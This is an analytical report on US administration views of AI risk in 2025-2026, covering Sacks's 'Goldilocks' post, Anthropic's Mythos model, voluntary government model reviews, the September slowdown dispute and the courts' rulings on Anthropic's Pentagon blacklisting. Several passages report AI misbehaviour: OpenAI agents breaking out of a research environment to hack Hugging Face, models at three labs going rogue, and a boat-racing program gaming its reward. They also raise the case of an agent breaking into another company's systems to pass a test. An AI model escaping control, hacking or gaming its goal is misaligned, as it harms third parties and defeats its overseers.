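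OpenAI suspected that Musk might be behind its critics, and Sacks similarly thought that Moskovitz and his fellow donors were behind his. Sacks had good evidence that those donors had funded many of the groups, but Goldman reported that OpenAI had offered little evidence of any link to Musk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that much of the safety community was quite critical of Musk's company, xAI.

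Steinhauser believed the subpoenas were meant "to silence critics, to intimidate them". OpenAI denied this, and its motive is hard to prove, but its critics were afraid. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Some nonprofit leaders would talk to Zeff only anonymously. They had just seen the president's AI adviser attack a company for its warnings and OpenAI demand their colleagues' private messages, and Zeff did not report which worried them more. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

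## The administration's view of which AI risks are real

Sacks and his colleagues accused Anthropic and the safety advocates of spreading fear, but they also gave their own warnings about China, censorship, surveillance and political bias in chatbots. They mostly dismissed the dangers that AI might improve itself beyond anyone's control or put huge numbers of people out of work.

### Losing to China

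Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes the Action Plan's claim that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump used the same idea against state laws in a December 2025 post, covered in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. He wrote that America was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but would soon lose its lead if fifty states had a say in approving AI.

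The next month Trump said the country was leading China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true. Experts and industry leaders said Chinese models were only a few months behind, though the United States had a much bigger advantage in the quality and number of its chips.

A short American lead over China supports part of the officials' case. If the lead is four months and only American developers pause for six months, China may overtake the United States. But few of the disputed rules would have stopped anyone's work, and a company can publish a safety protocol while it trains its next model. China also regulates AI, and Fortune's Jeremy Kahn pointed out that its rules on identifying AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

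The fear of China also fits poorly with Sacks's position on chips. Chips were the most secure part of the American lead, yet he had vocally supported looser export controls, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted. The officials' argument that exports would crowd out Chinese technology is more convincing for sales to the Gulf states than for sales to China itself.

### Orwellian AI and woke AI

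In August 2025, Sacks wrote that the most likely dystopia from AI was "a marriage of corporate and state power". He compared it to the Twitter Files, internal documents about content moderation and contacts with officials that Elon Musk released after buying Twitter. Sacks thought governments could turn a company's "Trust & Safety" work into censorship, and that this would be harder if there were several strong companies instead of one.

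He came to call this "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that governments or companies use to watch people and control what they read. He and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz discussed how it differed from "woke" AI, according to the topic list for a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation*. The worry is reasonable because chatbots often give people one answer, rather than a search engine's list of sources to compare, and people may not notice if somebody has changed that answer.

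This fear also gives Sacks a reason other than his investments to oppose an AI regulator. In August 2026 his podcast guest Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of a "maximalist" vision in which the company and the US government alone would decide who could use very powerful AI. Anthropic rejected the story behind Baker's accusation. But a system of government approval does bring the largest developers and the state closer together, and someone who fears that combination can oppose such a system without expecting to profit.

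Trump's complaint about woke AI was narrower. In July 2025 he signed an order to stop the federal government using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He later accused some states of trying to "embed DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in AI, and asked readers to remember "Black George Washington", as Raw Story's *Trump melts down over 'Black George Washington'* reported. He was referring to Google's image generator, which in early 2024 drew historical figures, including America's founders, as people of various races. The failure was real, but no state law had required it, so it is a poor argument for overriding the states.

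Sacks made the same complaint about Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused it of bringing in woke AI through Democratic states. Amodei replied that several studies had found Anthropic's models were not "uniquely politically biased", 404 Media reported. This is a good answer to the claim that Claude is more biased than its competitors, but it doesn't establish that Claude is neutral, since every leading model could lean the same way.

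The July order is also in some tension with the fear of Orwellian AI. If officials decide which models are too ideological for a federal contract, the government gains some influence over what AI tells people. A defender of the order could answer that any customer may choose its tools, and that developers can still sell the public whatever they like. That holds as long as a company is willing to maintain a separate version for the government. If it decides that one version is cheaper, the public will also get the model made to suit the government.

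By 2026, critics worried that the White House would use safety reviews to hold back models it considered woke, or to extract favours from their developers. Platformer wrote that some of this worry was justified, but it described such use only as a possibility and cited no actual case.

The administration was less consistent about surveillance. Officials had resented Anthropic's refusal to let law-enforcement contractors use Claude to monitor Americans. Klare reports that in June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum banning the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against citizens. The memorandum still lets agencies do any monitoring the law permits, which is roughly the limit OpenAI's policy had set.

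### The "Goldilocks" post

Sacks gave his fullest reasons for dismissing predictions of catastrophe on 9 August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on Marginal Revolution under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios for AI, both destructive and utopian.

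Sacks argued that the predictions depended on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, the best models scored about the same on standard tests, companies kept overtaking one another, models were becoming specialised, and AI still depended on people to set its goals. He called the situation "Goldilocks", or just right, because five American companies were competing hard and none controlled the technology.

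#### Similar models and changing leaders

Sacks's description of the market was fair for the time, although Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, couldn't tell which five companies he meant. Some of it still held a year later. Klare writes that when Anthropic revealed in 2026 that its Mythos model was extremely good at finding software flaws, experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities or would before long.

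But Sacks had stopped describing a five-way contest. In September 2026 he called the frontier market a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said led in market share, revenue growth and model ability, according to *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He was arguing against giving the two companies special treatment, so he had a reason to stress their power. In his August post he had allowed that the market might shrink to "a small number of players", but two companies are a much weaker protection against concentrated power than five.

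Similar scores can also hide real differences, because an easy test can't separate models that all do well on it. In August 2026 Fortune described a test made of 70 text games whose rules and aims the player has to work out. On the easiest games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all of them and other companies' models mostly solved 70 to 80 per cent. On the hardest, it solved 20 per cent and the others less than 5 per cent, a ratio of more than four to one. These results are a reason for caution about the clustering that Sacks saw, though one set of games can't establish a general lead.

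A larger difficulty is that close competition before a take-off is weak evidence of what happens once it starts. Suppose the second-best developer is three months behind. If the leader's AI begins to do research ten times as fast, the leader will make thirty months' worth of progress, measured at the earlier pace, before its rival reaches the same point. Sacks was right that a take-off had not happened by August 2025. But AI could not yet do most of the work of building AI, so people who expected a take-off would not necessarily have expected it by then.

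Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic" and that "this could change", but his headline claim, that the predictions had already failed, was bolder. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* cited Google, which came to dominate search after the industry already seemed well established. Axios meant that early leaders can lose their position, but the example also shows that a competitive market can end up with one dominant company.

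#### Specialised models

Sacks took comfort from the fact that models were developing strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics "as opposed to one model becoming all-knowing". But a model can do serious damage without being all-knowing. Mythos, a general language model, alarmed the government because it was very good at finding ways to break into computers. That skill is hard to separate from useful programming, since a system that can find dangerous mistakes to repair them can usually also find them for an attack.

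#### Goals and human supervision

Sacks wrote that "AI models are still at zero" in setting their own "objective function", the measure of success that a system is trained to pursue. He added that people have to give models context, prompt them heavily, check the results and repeat the process. He borrowed the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle", meaning that a person is still needed at the start and end of each job.

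The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued the opposite after OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He told Democracy Now! that the most advanced AI was no longer just a chatbot but more like an "alien type of being" that can have goals and pursue them in the world.

Neither description settles how dangerous the models are. People still choose what developers train AI to do, so Sacks may be strictly right about the objective function. But a system can do harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it. The program in Clark's old boat-racing example was given the goal of collecting points, and it set its boat on fire to do so. If a company tells an AI agent to pass a test and the agent breaks into another company's computers to find the answers, the second company is harmed regardless of who set the goal.

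Sacks's claim about human supervision has held up less well. The OpenAI models in the July attack broke out of a controlled research environment, according to Fortune, and nobody was checking each step and prompting the next. Most ordinary uses of AI still involve people, but Sacks had offered supervision as a reason to dismiss the extreme cases, where it is most likely to fail.

#### Jobs

From this division of labour, Sacks concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a person can. He preferred the saying that people will lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI better than they do. That could be true even if AI caused mass unemployment. If one accountant with AI can do the work of five, four may lose their jobs to the fifth, unless cheaper accounting brings in many more customers.

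Lichtenberg contrasted Sacks's optimism with a survey by the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that layoffs jumped 140 per cent in July 2025. The firm linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence, and companies that hired too many people may prefer to blame technology. The survey did not confirm the kind of collapse Amodei had forecast, but it also made Sacks's confidence look premature.

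#### Harm without a single leader

Sacks's conclusion wouldn't follow even if all his observations had been correct, because many predictions of disaster don't depend on one model getting far ahead of the others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use the second-best model if it is good enough. A company can also lose control of a system that is no better than its competitors'. TechSpot reported that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged within two weeks that their models had gone rogue.

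Competition may even make such accidents more likely. If each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance that at least one has an accident is almost 10 per cent. Each company also has more reason to rush its safety tests when four others are close behind.

Sacks quoted Srinivasan's prediction that similar models would produce "a balance of power" between groups of people and their AI systems. Such a balance might stop one group from using AI to rule the others, but it would do much less to prevent an accident or deter a criminal who doesn't mind retaliation. Open models have the same limitation. Sacks praised them for giving customers 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, which makes a monopoly less likely but also makes a capable model cheaper for someone who wants to misuse it.

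Mowshowitz's *AI #139* credits early safety thinkers with predicting deception, attempts to gain power, cyberattacks and AI that drives some users mad. But they wrongly expected AI to mostly avoid such behaviour until it was capable enough to get away with it. Mowshowitz considers this mistake very fortunate, because people can now study the problems in weaker systems. He supports the safety movement, so he is not a neutral judge, but his account fits the incidents of 2025 and 2026 better than Sacks's declaration that the predictions had simply failed.

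The Goldilocks post is therefore best read as an argument against one scenario, in which a single company's AI was about to take over the world in August 2025. It gave good reasons to doubt that scenario, but hardly any reason to stop worrying about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

### Other views inside the administration

The Action Plan, which Sacks had helped to write and Trump had released about two weeks before Sacks's post, took more of these risks seriously. It included measures on biosecurity, on testing frontier models, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. The plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. Clark said much the same in October.

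The plan presented most of these measures as matters of national security and reliable technology, and none of them required a developer to get permission for a model. This helps explain how Anthropic could praise the plan while Sacks kept attacking the company. The two sides agreed that the government should study dangerous capabilities, but disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and what companies should have to do.

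Vance's view was less clear. In Paris he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but in October he told Newsmax that AI would probably both help and hurt people. Kratsios was more consistently dismissive. Platformer quoted him complaining that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

Sacks had sounded more worried before he joined the government. He wrote in posts that he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's stated mission to create AGI. He thought the mission was useful if it motivated staff to make good products, but wrote that "to the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern." Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s nightmare* that Sacks had apparently deleted these posts.

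Sacks could have thought that AGI would be dangerous and later decided that it was much further away, as the Goldilocks post suggests, so these posts don't make him a hypocrite. They do make it harder for him to treat the same concern as obviously absurd in other people. He was more consistent about regulation, opposing government control both when AGI worried him and when it didn't. When Biden signed his AI order in 2023, Sacks praised America's "completely free and unregulated market for software development" and wrote that it had just ended.

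### Mythos and early access

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the government's behaviour in spring 2026. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview and wanted to raise the number to 120. The White House objected that this would be a security risk, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve the government, which Anthropic denied. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks, was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products.

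Officials also began to discuss whether the government should formally review powerful models before release, according to Platformer, which cited the New York Times. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The reviews would go through CAISI, the testing centre whose predecessor Commerce Secretary Lutnick had criticised a year earlier.

Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, wrote that the administration's contempt for safety concerns had turned into "a mild panic". That may overstate the change, since White House officials had recently been pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also lists agreements, which the Pentagon announced in May, to put eight companies' AI on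 its classified networks. The officials wanted to know what powerful models could do, but they also wanted to use them quickly and keep states from regulating them.

Trump hesitated over how far to go. On 21 May he called off a widely expected order to rein in AI (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). On 2 June he signed an order that set up the voluntary reviews.

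Klare explains that under the order, the National Security Agency decides when a system is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The government was to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, which companies could use to assess their own systems. Developers could then give the government and trusted partners early access to a model, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers used it. The order also created a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws and fix them.

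The order explicitly ruled out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. Krishnan said there would be "no FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The White House presented the order as the opposite of Biden's "top-down" approach. The order went further than Biden had by letting the government examine models directly instead of just receiving companies' reports, but it was less demanding in that developers could refuse.

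Klare describes the order, and the national security memorandum that followed four days later, as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance". He attributes this shift to several things, including Mythos, evidence that models were getting round limits people had set, and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use. In the memorandum, the administration called for rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies, but also told them to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Later that month the government temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models, so not all of its precautions were voluntary for the companies.

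### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, the argument moved from how to test models to whether to build them more slowly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay proposing a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Musk did so even though he competed with both companies and had backed Sacks against Anthropic in October 2025.

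Amodei's two main reasons were that AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported his worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or more. One attack doesn't establish that AI will be able to do anything on that scale within a year. But his forecast was much more specific than his warning about jobs, and it will be clear fairly soon whether he was right.

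#### Sacks's reply

Sacks answered on X that if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down, they should. If they didn't want superintelligence to exist, he wrote, the simplest course was to "agree not to build it". He objected to what they wanted from the government. Amodei had suggested an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss slowing down together, which Sacks thought would let them "form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product hurts them.

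He repeated the argument in interviews that week. He told Bloomberg that companies had a basic duty to make their products safe and shouldn't demand legal protection in return, and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic".

Much of this is sensible. Anthropic can hire more safety researchers or delay a release without asking anyone, and a company that believes its next model is too dangerous shouldn't need a law to stop it. Sacks also had good reason to be suspicious of a waiver, because companies legally allowed to agree to slow down could use the same meetings to keep prices up.

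A developer that slowed down alone could lose its place to another, and antitrust law can punish competitors for agreeing to slow down together. Sacks told developers to "agree" and dismissed the legal problem. Within about a week of his post, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relied on the companies' public statements. The lawsuit doesn't prove that they broke the law, but it suggests that the legal risk Amodei raised was real.

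Product liability also has limits, because it deters rich companies more than poor ones. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, has enough to lose that the threat of a lawsuit over $500 billion of damage should make it careful. A start-up worth $50 million that caused the same damage could lose only 0.01 per cent of that amount. Liability also works only if victims can trace the harm to a particular model and the courts are still functioning. It is therefore a good way to deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but works much less well for a catastrophe.

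Sacks accepted that liability might not be enough. In the Bloomberg interview, he supported narrow transparency standards and called audits a "good idea" if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. He had already questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, so on this point Sacks was open to something stricter than the law he had blamed for hurting start-ups.

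#### Trump's reply

Trump was far less careful. On 14 September he wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that "the robots will not be taking over", in a call Huang put on speakerphone for an audience at the All-In Summit. He said the push to slow AI might come from "political people" or from China.

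Huang broadly agreed with Trump. Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* that Huang called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but also praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt they were losing control. Huang had a financial incentive to doubt disaster, since Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown and its shares fell 3.4 per cent that day, so his respect for Coxon is more informative than his doubts.

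Two days later, Sacks took a different line on Coxon, describing the panic as a political ploy and suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if someone had planned the timing, that would not show whether Coxon was right about what Anthropic was building.

Sacks had spent a year arguing that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from the rules. Trump also undermined that argument by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right about the effect, the companies were asking for something against their own interests, which is a reason to think they were sincere.

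The president wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Taking credit for preventing harm is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax. Relying on the president as the only guardrail also fits badly with Sacks's fear of concentrated power, since it makes the safety of AI depend on one official.

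Trump and Sacks also differed about what companies should be free to do. Sacks opposed an industry-wide slowdown but told individual companies to go ahead with their own. Trump said he would not allow development to slow and promised to create an "AI Force", according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). He had no obvious way to make a private company train its next model sooner, so in practice he was promising not to help with a slowdown.

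By the end of the month the White House had settled on a position closer to Sacks's. On 29 September Trump announced an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to "self-police", according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). Many of the executives who came to Washington for the accord had recently called for a slowdown. Venture capitalists and founders meeting in San Francisco in October were delighted with the hands-off approach, ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported.

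### How far the view changed

The administration changed its mind about testing more than about risk. Government experts were examining private companies' models before release, an idea that officials had mocked a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had told the New York Times in February 2026, before Mythos, that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". But when Lutnick renamed the testing centre in June 2025, he had already listed cybersecurity among the "demonstrable risks" it should study. Because of Mythos, officials had to deal immediately with a risk they had already accepted in principle.

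Hacking was also an easy risk for officials to accept because it was familiar, it involved an obvious foreign enemy, and the government could respond by using more American AI. Someone could agree with the entire Goldilocks post and still want to know whether a new model could shut down a hospital's computers. Loss of control was harder to accept because taking it seriously might mean developing AI more slowly, which would conflict with the race against China.

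The July attack on Hugging Face belonged to both categories. An official could treat it as a cyberattack and respond with better defences, which would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI system. Amodei treated it as evidence that developers couldn't control what they had built. The June order was much better suited to the first interpretation, because it selected models for review by how well they could hack. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't measure whether it will break into a computer without being asked.

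## Effects on the political standing of safety-minded firms and groups

In spring 2026 some federal officials were removing Anthropic's models from government computers while others were trying to get agencies access to its newest one. The administration's position, which Platformer called "nonsensical", makes it hard to judge how the 2025 quarrel affected Anthropic. The parts of the company's political standing (its access to officials, government business, influence on law, and reputation with customers and voters) did not rise or fall together.

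| | Before October 2025 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Some contact, but no invitation to the White House dinner for technology executives | Amodei meets officials and senators in Washington | Contact with several agencies about Mythos, alongside lawsuits against the Pentagon |
| Government business | Defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and a $1 offer to federal agencies | Same agreements, but the Pentagon wants the usage limits removed | One court strikes down a blacklisting and another upholds a parallel one |
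| Influence on law | Backs SB 53, which California adopts | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Voluntary federal testing, no binding federal rules |
| Annualised revenue | $1 billion in January | $7 billion in October | About $65 billion in August |

Anthropic's worst troubles came in 2026, after Sacks's accusations. But other officials made the decisions that hurt the company, and they gave other reasons.

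### Contracts, testimony and the December visit

When Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, the company was well established in government. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 Claude received the highest federal security certifications for unclassified cloud work. The defence agreement followed in July, and in August Anthropic arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

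Spread over two years, the full $200 million from these deals would be only about 1.4 per cent of the annualised revenue that Amodei reported that October. The deals were more useful as references, since a bank will more readily trust a supplier that has passed a Pentagon review. Anthropic kept both the deals and their value as references after the October quarrel. The Pentagon's file records no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until late February 2026, which supports Sacks's claim that he wasn't trying to cut the company off.

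Anthropic tried to improve relations in early December. On 2 December Tarun Chhabra, one of the former Biden officials whose hiring had angered the White House, testified to a Republican-chaired Senate subcommittee. In his written statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said that Biden's administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead in AI. He praised Trump's first administration for restricting chipmaking equipment, and his second for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced, out of China. By criticising a government he had worked for, Chhabra pointedly answered the complaint about partisan hiring.

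But he did not compromise on chips. He told the senators that the best American designs were about four times as capable as China's, and that American companies probably made a hundred times as many chips. He urged the administration to resist pressure to sell China the H200, which is less powerful than a Blackwell but much better than the H20. Trump allowed those sales the following week. Anthropic could still get a hearing in Congress, but it could not change the president's mind on the policy it cared about most.

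Amodei visited Washington on 4 December and met administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that they discussed AI policy, export controls and the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race. An Anthropic spokesperson called the conversations "productive and substantive". Jones wrote that the administration saw the company as a drag on its efforts to stay ahead of China. A week later Trump signed his order against state AI laws, so the visit had no visible effect on policy.

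### The dispute over permitted uses

A more serious disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon was discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons kill people without human control. Its policy for military users already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Like the September dispute over law-enforcement contractors, this one was about whether a developer could refuse the government a lawful use.

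Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for them, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy one set of phone location records, but a model could combine hundreds of such sets into a profile of everyone in a city. Each step might be legal even though no legislator had considered the result.

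The Pentagon had a reasonable case too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested on 4 December, the day of Amodei's visit, that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would sound like a veto to a commander, since an officer under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

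On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing any lawful use. His memorandum had a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The heading resembles Sacks's complaints about doomers, but the requirement applied to every supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation treats a company's product as a danger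 to national security and the act would treat it as essential. On 26 February, Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for.

### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts.

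Agencies obeyed quickly. The State Department cancelled its Anthropic work "per POTUS", and the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. A loss of $3 billion would have been less than 5 per cent of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic had reached by August.

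Anthropic's growth suggests that most customers either ignored the label or didn't mind it. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026. The government used the higher valuation to argue that Anthropic had not suffered. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, answered that she had blocked the measures on 26 March, four weeks after Trump's post. The valuations are therefore weak evidence of what a lasting ban would have done.

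### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The case before Lin covered the designation under a 2010 law on the Pentagon's sensitive information systems, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The case before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, covered the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

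Lin called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" when she first blocked them, in a passage reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Her final ruling of 27 August explains how she reached that view. Anthropic first had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

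Much of Lin's evidence came from the government's own documents. The whole official justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. According to the memorandum, the danger had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, wanted a role in approving operations, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Michael also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and raised its clearance. The threat of a designation came only after the disagreement became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

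Lin also found that the government's security argument had lost most of its support. Michael had warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic altering or disabling Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation, that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the 2010 law didn't authorise the designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

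The D.C. Circuit disagreed on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking that Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin had given little weight to one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Katsas was more concerned about what could happen in a war, and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

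On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of the law because she did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk Congress had in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

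The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were reviewing partly different actions. A dispute about contract terms is a good explanation of why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a contractor should drop Claude from work unrelated to the military. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those broader measures. The majority's explanation is plausible for the narrower exclusion from military systems, although it has to be reconciled with Michael's complaints about the press.

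Supporters of the Pentagon thought Lin had missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders shouldn't have to live with. His argument is a good reason to find another supplier, but a much weaker reason to apply a label meant for saboteurs.

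### Whether the 2025 accusations led to the ban

Both courts attributed the designation to the contract dispute or to Anthropic's public statements about it. Neither traced it to Sacks's charges of regulatory capture and fear-mongering. Trump, Hegseth and Michael were the officials who acted. Sacks was still the AI czar in February, but Lin's long account of the record does not describe him as taking part in the decision.

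Some of the language resembled Sacks's earlier criticism of Anthropic. He had linked the company to effective altruism in May and accused it of promoting "Woke AI" in October. Hegseth's post accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, and Trump called it woke. A White House spokesperson also called it woke when Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The word "woke" was a weak description of Anthropic's product. Amodei had pointed out in October that the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found the company's main model less politically biased than those of most large competitors.

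The most likely effect of the 2025 accusations was to make severe treatment of Anthropic easier to justify. An official who already thought of the company as a left-wing lobby would be quicker to see a refusal as sabotage. This is a guess about people's thinking, and the timing supports it only modestly, because the Pentagon kept negotiating for months after October and was still exchanging drafts with Amodei after the ban.

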